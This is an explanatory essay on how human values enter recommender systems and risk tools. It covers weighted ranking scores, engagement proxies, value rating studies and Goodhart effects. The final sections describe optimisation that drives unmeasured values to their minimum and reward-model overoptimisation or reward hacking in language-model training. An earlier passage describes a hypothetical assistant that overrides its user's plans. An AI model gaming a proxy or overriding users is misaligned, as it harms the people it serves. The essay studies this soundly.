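# Specifying human values for predictive systems: diversity, individual autonomy and the prevention of harm

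## What does a predictive system optimise, and where do values enter it?

A predictive system is software that estimates a future behaviour or outcome and uses the estimate to rank, select or decide. Recommender systems and risk tools are two common kinds. A recommender system selects and ranks items for a user, such as posts in a social media feed, films on a streaming service or products in an online shop. A risk tool scores people by the estimated chance of an outcome, such as reoffending or dropping out of school, and an institution acts on the score.

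Each of these systems optimises a number, which engineers call its objective. People do not hold their values as numbers, so somebody has to translate them. Value specification is the work of stating what people value in a form that a system can optimise or that can constrain it. Much of this work is done through choices that look like technical details, such as a weight in a formula or the cut-off for a score.

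Arguments about predictive systems often raise three concerns: diversity, autonomy and the prevention of harm. A system that repeatedly selects what a person will probably respond to can reduce the diversity of what they see. It can also threaten their autonomy, meaning their capacity to form, revise and act on their own values. For example, a feed can change what its users want, and a risk score can lead to restrictions on someone for something they have not done. Preventing harm is also proposed as a more achievable goal, since designers may never be able to state everything people value but can perhaps name what to avoid. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) doubt that this is enough, because a rule against false stories does not determine which true stories a news recommender should show.

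### How a recommender builds a feed

Most large recommenders share a basic design. Stray and colleagues, who include practitioners from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, describe it in simplified form. The design starts with a pool of items. A newspaper's recommender draws on the paper's own articles, a music service's on publishers' catalogues, and a social network's on its users' posts. Moderators and their software remove items that break the platform's rules. The remaining steps happen when a user opens the app.

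A fast, rough model first cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, says the model keeps about 500 posts from a user's friends, pages and groups. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models* (Kistler, Moore, Firooz and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's system has a few milliseconds to find 2,000 suggested posts among several million.

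A slower and more accurate model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of several actions. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions in the notes to a May release of its feed code, including liking, replying and reposting, but also blocking the author and reporting the post. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's ranker, which predicts, among other things, "long dwell" (staying on a post for longer than a set time, which varies by post type) and "contribution" (a like, a comment or a share).

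The system combines the probabilities into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Many systems then compare the top posts with one another and break up runs of the same kind. Finally, the platform logs what the user did and trains the model on the log. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily with the newest interactions.

That last step creates a feedback loop, because the next version of the model trains on people's reactions to posts that earlier versions picked for them. The log contains no reactions to posts they were never shown. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) makes a related criticism of research in the field, arguing that a test that rewards a model for guessing a user's next click measures how well it reproduces the past and gives it no credit for finding something better.

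### The weighted score

Combining the probabilities takes one line of arithmetic. For each action k the designers choose a weight w, the model supplies a probability P, and the post's score is the sum of the products:

score = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ

For example, a user might have a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. If a like and a comment both have weight 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If the weight of a comment rises to 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B ranks first even though the predictions haven't changed. The order changes when the comment weight passes 3, where both posts score 0.13.

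Better data about this user's clicks improves P, but no amount of it can settle whether a comment is worth more than three likes. Someone at the company sets that weight by judging what matters.

A company can tune its weights by experiment, but the experiment needs a measure of success. Hertel and colleagues name LinkedIn's key measures as time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. They report that their new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments or reshares by 3.52% in tests on live users. Those are solid results about engagement, but the tests did not measure whether professionals are better off for spending 2.10% more time on LinkedIn. If the company tuned the weights against the same measures, it would still be making a value judgement, through its choice of measures rather than its choice of weights.

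The weights in a real system can be very unequal. When Twitter (now X) published its ranking code in 2023, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a set of weights in the documentation. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered for 75. At face value, one reply counted as much as 54 likes. With these weights, and with replies in place of comments, post B in the example scores 0.83 and post A scores 0.32.

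X has since replaced that system and put the new code on GitHub in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The formula in X's notes is again a weighted sum, with positive weights for actions such as likes and reposts and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. The notes omit the sizes of the weights, so an outsider can see that a probable report lowers a post's score but not how many probable replies would offset it.

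The weights are the most visible judgement in the formula, but designers also choose which actions to include and how to define them. Any action they leave out has, in effect, a weight of zero, including everything for which the app has no button, such as learning something or changing one's mind for a good reason. LinkedIn's definition of "contribution" groups likes with comments, and angry comments with grateful ones.

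The sum also cannot measure diversity, because it scores posts one at a time and diversity is a property of a whole set. X's model cannot compare candidate posts with each other, which keeps each score independent of the rest of the batch. Variety has to come from a later step, which lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. Meta similarly tries to avoid showing several videos in a row. Both companies choose which kind of variety to protect, but a feed with twenty authors and no consecutive videos can still present a single point of view.

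### Engagement as a proxy

A server can record all the actions in the score. Such recorded behaviour, from clicks and comments to viewing time, is usually called engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or some other party. On that definition, engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters.

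A proxy can be off by different amounts for different people. If older users read more slowly, a system that uses dwell time (the seconds spent on a page) to measure satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. Dwell time also depends on whether an item was the first one the user clicked in a list. People click for reasons that have little to do with their preferences, such as habit or not knowing what else is available. The gap between a proxy and its target can grow once a system optimises for the proxy.

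Meta says in an undated explanation of how Facebook ranks posts that it combines more than 100 prediction models because no single prediction perfectly gauges a post's value to the user. Combining models helps to the extent that they err in different directions. If they all measured attention, the combination would still miss whatever attention doesn't capture. Meta does collect one kind of non-behavioural evidence by asking some users whether a post was "worth your time", and it trains models to predict the answer for other posts. Stray and colleagues report that predicting survey answers is common in industry. They consider it promising but warn that a predicted answer is still a proxy and can drift away from what people would say.

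Surveys reach a tiny fraction of users, and paid raters, the other main source of evidence about value, are expensive. Behavioural data is more plentiful by many orders of magnitude, which probably explains much of its dominance. Academic researchers have less excuse for relying on it, but Said, Pera and Ekstrand complain that their field treats behaviour "as truth". Their paper is an avowed polemic, but it cites a systematic review of evaluation-focused studies from 2017 to 2022 in which 32% used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. Measures of diversity, novelty and fairness remain rare. According to Said and colleagues, researchers now discuss user autonomy but seldom account for it when they design or evaluate systems.

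### What language models have changed

Some platforms now build parts of this pipeline from language models, the technology behind chatbots. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at YouTube adapted one to find candidate videos. They give every video a short code that reflects its content, then train the model further on watch histories and video descriptions until it can handle the codes much as it handles words. The model then generates the codes of videos that the user is likely to click. The final stage of training uses videos that users clicked, and a "handcrafted reward signal" determines how much each click counts, so people still decide which clicks are more valuable.

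LinkedIn uses separate models to pick candidate posts and to rank them. Kistler and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3, a language model from Meta, to pick candidates from the text of posts and profiles. Hertel and colleagues also tried language models for ranking, but settled on a purpose-built transformer (the type of neural network that language models also use) because it offered the best mix of results and running cost. It reads up to 1,000 posts from a member's history and the member's reactions to them. A small language model supplies a numerical summary of each member's profile, which helps most with members who have fewer than ten recorded actions. The predictions then go into an objective function "via weights", as before.

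X calls its ranker "Grok-based", after the language model of its sister company xAI. It took the transformer code from Grok and adapted it to predict actions from a user's history of likes, replies and shares. X also says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system. Those features were inputs to the prediction. Human judgement still enters through the weights, which the formula applies to the predictions afterwards.

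All of this comes from the companies' own accounts, which omit some stages of the pipeline. The accounts agree that language models have changed how platforms find candidates and how well they know a new user, but that which behaviour counts, and for how much, remains a separate choice.

### How a risk tool turns a record into a decision

The person a risk tool scores is rarely the person who reads the score. Otherwise the process is similar. In a hypothetical case, a school district wants to find pupils who are likely to drop out, so that it can intervene in time.

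A school district that wants to predict which pupils will drop out first needs a target, a database column that marks past pupils as dropouts or not. If the column marks everyone who failed to graduate within four years, it includes a girl who moved abroad, a boy who left for a job he wanted and a pupil who lost a year to illness, though only some of them had the problem that worries the district. The difficulty is worse in criminal justice, where officials care about new crimes but their databases record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Like clicks, these targets are proxies for the outcomes people care about.

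Next the district trains a model on the records of past pupils, including their grades and absences. Those records reflect what the schools did at the time. If teachers used to give extra help to pupils with many absences, and the help worked, the model will associate absences with only a small increase in risk. That estimate applies under the old policy, so the district would be making a bad mistake if it took the low scores as a reason to stop helping.

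The model then gives each current pupil a probability p of dropping out, and the district has to choose a threshold above which it will act. Suppose that missing a pupil who goes on to drop out has a cost M, and that acting on a pupil who would have graduated anyway has a cost F. Suppose also, generously, that the action always works. Acting is then better than doing nothing when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

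p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the district should act on any pupil whose predicted risk is above 0.1. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad, it is 0.9. At a threshold of 0.1, even if the model is perfectly calibrated, nine in ten of the pupils right at the threshold would have graduated without intervention. Whether that is acceptable depends on M and F, which come from people's judgement about how bad each error is. If the action works only some of the time, the threshold should be higher, and the prediction is not evidence of whether the action works.

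The harm an error does depends in turn on what the district does with the pupils it flags. Offering free tutoring to a pupil who doesn't need it wastes a few afternoons, but a mistaken transfer out of the academic track could deprive a pupil of a university place. A score of 0.3 may be high enough to justify tutoring but far too low to justify a transfer, so the district has to decide on the action before it can pick a sensible threshold. An institution that reuses an old score for a new purpose therefore changes the values in its system without changing the model.

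### Putting values in on purpose

Since values get into these systems anyway, designers may as well put them in deliberately. Value-sensitive design tries to do this by having designers work out whom their choices affect and take account of those people's values. Stray and colleagues adopt a definition of values as what people "consider important in life". For a recommender, those affected include users, content creators, the platform and non-users, such as residents of a quiet place to which the recommender suddenly sends crowds.

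To get a working list of values, the group merged four existing compilations, added some items by hand and had about 40 participants from companies, universities and civil society groups rate and discuss the result. They do not claim the list is universal, and the values on it conflict. For example, a platform that respects privacy should probably not try to guess whether a user has a disease, but an early warning might be useful.

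A predictive system can act on a value only once the value has been turned into a measurement. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, looked at how large platforms had done this and found a common process, which they call values engineering, in which people label examples according to some value and engineers train a classifier on the labels. Clickbait was an early case. Recommenders that ranked by predicted clicks favoured lurid headlines over good articles. To correct this, engineers at Yahoo and Facebook added dwell time (how long a user spends on an item), and Facebook compared a post's clicks with its shares. Hand-made measures like these were too crude even for a fairly uncontroversial concept, so Facebook and Flipboard, a news app, had people label clickbait and trained models to recognise it.

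Designers identify a concept, define it with a set of labelled examples that they keep up to date, and adjust the recommender to show more or less of whatever a classifier trained on those examples detects. The adjustment can be an extra objective in training, a test that any new version must pass before launch, or a direct change to the ranking when the user opens the feed. In the last case, the classifier's output can become another term in the weighted sum, and someone must choose its weight as well, such as a negative weight for clickbait.

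The process is longer for a positive value. Stray and colleagues in 2022 described a hypothetical news service that wants its readers to see more political perspectives. Raters judge whether sets of articles contain constructive contributions from several sides, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the ranking takes the predictions into account. The company then tests the new ranking on live users. If diversity rises and engagement falls, teams within the company negotiate over whether to keep the change. If they keep it, they set a limit on how far later changes may reduce the gain in diversity. The plan also assumes that more varied articles make readers more tolerant, for which the evidence is mixed. The account relies on the experience of practitioners among the authors, because companies have published little about how they make such decisions.

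The 2021 paper describes several weaknesses of values engineering. It is reactive, dealing with problems one at a time and often after they have spread. A fix can create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, optimising for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Each round of research, labelling and training takes months if not years. The problems that get attention are the ones that designers and their friends notice, so the designers' own moral views count for more than anyone else's. Stray and colleagues want users and other affected people to have a say from the start. One way to do this could be to base rankings on values that users have stated.

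Measuring the result is also difficult. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it intended as a proxy for well-being. With so many users, the effects could have been large, for better or worse. Three years later, the company had published nothing on whether well-being had improved.

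## Why is it hard to state what people value?

Facebook could not tell from its counts of comments and shares whether people's lives had improved. Collecting more evidence about what people want would remove some of the obstacles to specifying their values. Others would remain even if a company had a perfect record of everything its users had ever done, because they concern how to interpret the record or whether it contains a single right answer.

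### The same behaviour fits opposite values

Suppose a woman opens a video app at 11 p.m. and is still watching at 1 a.m. Her watch history would be the same whether she loves the videos and is spending the night as she wants to, or would rather be asleep and is bad at stopping.

Economists call the preferences that a person's choices suggest her revealed preferences. Inferring what she wants from her watch history, for example, assumes that she chooses what she most wants. Without that assumption, we have to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it from the same observations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

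They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number according to how much the person wants it. The "planner" p turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's reasoning and bias. The result is a policy π, a rule for what the person does in every situation. A pair fits the observations if

p(R) = π

Any reward function can satisfy this equation. Choose R freely, then define p as a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Nobody would believe in such a planner, but a less silly alternative fits just as well. Take the true pair and reverse both halves. −R gives low numbers to everything the woman wants, and −p pursues the opposite of any reward, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two reversals then cancel:

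(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A woman who keeps watching videos might love them and pick the ones she likes best, or she might hate them and reliably pick the ones she hates most. Both explanations predict that she keeps watching, but software that tried to help her would have to do opposite things depending on which was true.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate the pair. Flipping two signs adds almost nothing to a program, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule. A believable account is probably longer, because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, it would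 have to state how much irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for different goods, since the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that believable accounts are complex, but their result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on this. That result does assume a programming language in which flipping a sign is a short operation.

The proof also assumes that the observer already knows π completely. A recommender that predicted every click perfectly would be no closer to knowing what its users want. Yet people regularly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, and most friends of the woman with the video app would probably tell her to go to bed. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because an observer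 cannot get them from behavior alone, and they hope that a few such assumptions plus enough data would be sufficient.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model on one such assumption. It treats a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's actual ones. The paper compares the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will not refill it. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make users happy, so greed does not cause its failures.

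A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user stays for as long as system 1 keeps reaching for the next item, which it does with probability p each time. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and gives nothing in return. For a user who visits at all, the expected totals are

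session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, for instance, the totals change as follows:

| p, the pull of "one more item" | Session length (items) | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |

If p rises further, the user expects a visit to do more harm than good and quits, so session length falls from 15 items to zero. A company that tuned p to maximise session length would therefore choose the value at which its users gain nothing from the product. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever only p changes. They see the same pattern in heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

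Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and the posts hold system 2's interest for 14 items instead of 10, the session is as long as in the third row of the table, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1. Someone who looks only at session length can't tell these two cases apart. Items that tempt system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2, in which case benefit can rise with p at first and then fall.

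This model is theoretical and does not measure how often real sessions outlast their benefit. It also assumes that system 2's preferences are the ones that count. Someone who thinks an idle evening can be worth more than the plans it displaced would judge the same session differently, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, no record of sessions could prove them wrong.

### Wanting something and valuing it

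Even a complete account of what someone wants might not describe what is valuable. Heather Roff, a scholar of international politics, draws this distinction in *the value alignment problems problem* (2017), an essay on the blog Duck of Minerva. When she pressed AI researchers on what "value-aligned" meant, they typically said it meant aligned with the user's values. She takes this to mean the user's preferences, or what is valuable from that person's point of view. Objective values, by contrast, would hold whatever anyone preferred. Her examples are rights and duties, connected with values such as life, freedom and privacy. Moral philosophers dispute whether objective values exist, and Roff acknowledges that a relativist would want systems aligned with particular people or communities.

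She illustrates the danger with an imaginary "BFF app", a digital best friend that maximises its user's values. The app detects stress and clears the user's calendar, including necessary meetings. When the user asks for directions to lunch with a new friend, it calculates that the user has enough friends and gives directions to somewhere remote. Both mishaps happen because the app misjudges what the user wants, so explaining them doesn't require objective values. Her stronger case is a user with misanthropic preferences, which the app learns correctly and satisfies. To refuse such a user, the app would need some standard other than the user's preferences.

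A reply published with the essay at Duck of Minerva defends preferences on the grounds that people want more than income and pleasure and, except in cases of extreme narcissism, also care about the well-being of others. A faithful model of one person's preferences would therefore rule out most harm to other people. That seems right for most users, but not for the misanthrope. The reply also leaves open whose preferences a system should include when people's preferences conflict, which Roff considers a moral and political choice.

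*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering records too little, even if every user is kind. It can record that someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, but not whether they do so out of ambition or because of social pressure. It also omits reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the two orderings look like a difference in taste. But the first group may be defending the search for truth and the second human dignity, and each could try to answer the other's argument. Reasons also help people apply a value to situations that nobody has ranked.

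Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" instead. These structured representations would separate values from passing tastes and addictions, include shared norms, and keep the reasons behind a value so that it can guide decisions in new cases. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant establishes that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The researchers think principles written in plain language are not enough, because ordinary text has no agreed structure for what a value is. They warn that automated moderators working from such text may ban members of minorities who are reclaiming a slur.

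People who favour using preferences to specify values have ways of correcting them. Some economists set aside choices made under conditions such as addiction. Others adjust preferences for bias and missing information, or appeal to meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. If these corrections worked, a system could discount compulsive scrolling without a new theory of value. Edelman and colleagues object that every correction relies on a judgement from outside the preferences, such as what counts as full information. They are right, but thick models also rely on outside judgement, because someone has to decide that love is a value and a craving is not. Thick models could offer a place to write that decision down so that other people can dispute it. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical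 so far, with few implementations.

### Conflict without a common scale

Even a person who could state all their values perfectly would find that some conflict. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged 19 basic human values around a circle, which *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) used to study social media posts. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while values on opposite sides are in tension, such as self-enhancement and concern for others, or openness to change and conservation. When values are combined into a single objective, their weights determine in advance how such conflicts are resolved.

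Choosing the weights is harder if the values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of comparison. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, acknowledge that people's preferences may be incomplete for this reason. Their method still assigns each person a positive weight for each value, with the weights adding up to 1, and scores each option by the weighted sum. They chose this form because it is simple and easy to interpret.

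Consider a made-up choice between two designs for a health app. Design A never guesses whether a user is ill, and it scores 0.8 for privacy and 0.2 for health. Design B warns users of probable illness, and it scores 0.3 for privacy and 0.6 for health. If privacy has weight w and health has weight 1 − w, A wins when

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.3w + 0.6(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 4/9. A wins above that weight, B wins below it, and the two tie exactly at 4/9. No weight represents a person who thinks that neither design is better and that they aren't equally good either.

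Philosophers test for that attitude by slightly improving one of the two options. If the options were exactly equal, the improvement should settle the choice. But a student who is torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a violinist will probably still be torn after hearing that doctors earn £100 a year more than she thought. So the two careers weren't equal for her, although neither was better. In a weighted sum, by contrast, any improvement to a weighted score breaks a tie, however small it is.

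The student does choose in the end, and a feed has to put something at the top. An observer can often find a weight that fits the choice afterwards, but that weight may only describe how one hard decision came out. A system that applies it to the next thousand cases treats it as a fixed rate of exchange between values.

Designers can avoid setting a rate of exchange between values by turning one of them into a constraint, a minimum that every option must meet. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, note that modellers often handle fairness this way. But someone still has to choose the minimum. An option that falls below it is rejected however well it does on other values, and any further gain in the constrained value above the minimum doesn't count.

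### Disagreement about what expresses a value

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let members of a society weigh values differently, and they group people with similar weights. But they assume that a society largely agrees on what each value means in a given setting, so people asked which of two options better serves a value would tend to give the same answer. They tested their method on data about train journeys. Epstein and colleagues, working with social media posts, found much less agreement than Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume.

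In May 2024, the researchers had 281 people in the United States install a browser extension that copied about 265,000 posts from their X feeds. After filtering these posts, the researchers took a sample that included more of the posts that seemed to express rarer values. They then recruited Americans to rate the sample and trained them on what the values mean. Those who did badly on a short test could not continue. The remaining 1,079 raters each judged how strongly 30 posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

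One post said that not all disabilities are visible. All its raters agreed that it strongly expressed universal concern, the value closest to equality, and that it did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some saw the post as a reminder to be humble when judging other people, while others saw little humility in it.

To measure agreement, the researchers compared how two sets of ratings ranked the 19 values for the same post. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

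| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, without further training | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A personalised model | 0.334 |

The personalised model combined the trained GPT-4o's ratings with the person's own answers to 25 calibration questions. The researchers had picked those 25 in an earlier study of 51 people because the questions captured most of the ways raters differed.

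All five correlations are low, but this measure exaggerates disagreement. If one rater gives a single point to humility, another gives a single point to caring, and both give zeros to everything else, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is slightly negative. If both raters give only zeros, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers have to leave the pair out. Epstein and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the correlations in absolute terms. The average distance between one person's rating and the consensus of the others is easier to interpret. It was 1.1 points on the 0-to-6 scale, ranging from 0.4 for personal security to 1.6 for caring and humility.

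Some of the disagreement is predictable. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. This may partly explain why a few calibration answers improve the predictions.

This is a problem for values engineering because a classifier that gives each post one label for humility will be wrong for many users, by their own understanding of the word. Personalised labels could solve this within one person's feed, but they wouldn't help with a rule that applies to everyone, such as a limit on how widely disrespectful posts can spread, because that rule needs one definition of respect. The study covers only American raters and posts on X, so it's unclear how much people disagree elsewhere.

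### When the measure changes the value

People's values can change while someone is measuring them. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their Fitbits' daily step goal. He doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when someone with rich or half-formed values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number from an institution, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own life. Another of his examples is someone who joins Twitter to meet people and ends up preoccupied with follower counts.

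His main evidence is about law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among applicants after *US News and World Report* began to rank the schools. Before the ranking, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal career, because schools had different missions. Afterward, most applicants chose mainly by rank. Employers care about rank too, so some of these applicants were just responding to incentives. But according to Espeland and Sauder, a majority seemed to care about the rank itself.

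Nguyen uses a separate term, value collapse, for the way an overly explicit value can narrow a person's attention. According to *Value Collapse*, the Royal Institute of Philosophy's summary of one of his lectures, people look most carefully at what matters to them. A precise metric draws a sharp boundary around what matters, so they become less willing to look beyond it. They then miss the experiences that would have shown them the metric was incomplete. For example, someone devoted to step counts may never paddle a canoe across a quiet lake, since paddling adds few steps, and may never find out that exercise can be calming.

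Grades can work in the same way. A teacher who judges a course by its grades has less reason to notice whether the students have become curious. Nguyen observed in an interview with Persuasion that grades may not even track learning, because he could raise his students' grades by setting an easier test.

Nguyen offers value collapse as a possible explanation of why explicit metrics go wrong, but an episode from his own life suggests that such collapse has limits. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. His misery led him to aim for climbing elegantly instead, and he flourished. The scale had narrowed his aims, but it hadn't stopped him from noticing that he was unhappy. Collapse is perhaps more likely when a person has never experienced the missing good, since they wouldn't miss it.

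Numbers also have benefits. Grades let a university compare applicants from schools it knows nothing about. A law school ranking gives applicants with no lawyers in the family some of the information that insiders already had. Measurement also helps outsiders hold an institution to account. Without published figures, they could not hold Facebook to its promise of well-being.

Nguyen accepts that metrics motivate people and make decisions easy to justify in public, and that some people buy a Fitbit because they want the numbers to influence them. He also doesn't object to a proxy that its user keeps reviewing. A person can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel better, and pick another target if they don't. But a warning published with a metric may not be enough to prompt such a review. The United Nations published the Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality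 of life, with a lengthy report explaining how crude it was. Governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about their rank, though it brought no concrete reward.

A company that runs a recommender can review its proxy in the same way, but it needs evidence other than the number it optimises.

### What more data could settle

The best way to improve predictions of how a particular person reads a post is probably to collect more ratings. Epstein and colleagues made progress with only 25 answers per person, and longer questionnaires or better language models might improve the predictions further. But two people who disagree about humility would still disagree, however good the predictions became.

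Behavioural data becomes more useful once designers have decided what counts as a mistake, but they cannot make that decision from clicks alone. If they side with system 2, for instance, they could ask users the morning after a session whether it was worth it, and use the answers to learn which kinds of post keep people watching after they stop benefiting. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little extra data of this sort could help.

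Data could also show how people weigh privacy against health when they have to choose, but it couldn't establish that they weigh them correctly or that the same weighting applies to all such choices. Similarly, Roff and a defender of preferences could agree on every fact about what users want and still disagree about whether a system should serve the misanthrope.

More data can worsen value collapse if it gives people more scores to chase. Open-ended conversations and complaints are slower to collect and hard to add up, but they let people mention things nobody had thought to measure.

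## What happens when an incomplete statement of values is optimised?

An objective that leaves something out can do harm even if it usually goes along with what its designers value, because optimising it can break that connection. In feeds that nobody has tuned for comments, more comments may usually mean more benefit to users, but tuning a feed for comments can change that. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s. He wrote that a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" it, a phrase that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) applies to machine learning. Goodhart's law is now usually put more bluntly, as the claim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Students who want a high grade average, for example, can take easier courses.

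*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even when a proxy correlates positively with its target, whatever maximises the proxy may not maximise the target. This doesn't mean that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. Whether either happens depends on the measure, the choices open to the system and the setting.

### An objective with missing attributes

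In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a mathematical model of a designer who can't list everything that matters. They describe the state of the world, s, by L attributes, all of which the designer cares about. The designer's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost that also rises with every attribute.

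The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on J of the L attributes, where J < L. The system then moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as possible. The designer knows nothing else about how the system will behave.

Theorem 1 describes where the system ends up. If the state settles at some point s*, then every attribute k that the proxy leaves out is at its floor:

s*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned k

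The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the system has settled on a final state in which an unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor. Lowering k slightly frees resources without changing the proxy score, because the proxy doesn't depend on k. The system can use those resources to slightly increase some attribute j that the proxy does include. This new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the system had not settled. The argument holds however much the designer cares about k, because even a tiny gain in j raises the proxy score, no matter how large the loss in k.

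Optimising an incomplete statement of values isn't always harmful. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, whose sum cannot exceed 5 and neither of which can fall below zero. If true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone, the system sets y to 5 and x to 0. That gives a utility of 10, the highest possible. Whether pushing the missing attributes to their minimums does harm depends on how much they contribute to utility and on what the system gains in exchange.

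### A recommender that goes past its best point

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is their sum, A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Suppose the feed begins in chronological order, with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being, at (1, 1, 7, 7). The squares add up to exactly 100, so any gain now has to come at the expense of something else. If the system raises A and B together and lets C and D fall together, it passes through these states:

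| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up one unit of diversity adds about seven units of revenue, because the squared cost of an attribute rises faster the higher the attribute already is. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the rate is one for one. At (7, 7, 1, 1) giving up a unit of diversity adds only a seventh of a unit of revenue, but the system still makes the trade. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by almost 1.9. A company that watched only the proxy would see it rise at every step and get no sign that utility had peaked.

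The starting values and floors of zero are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example for every pair of attributes a designer might choose, and utility eventually declined each time. Similar curves also appear outside toy examples. Neth cites 2023 experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained systems on a simplified reward model and saw comparable overoptimisation. Developers of language models still train on simplified reward models because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

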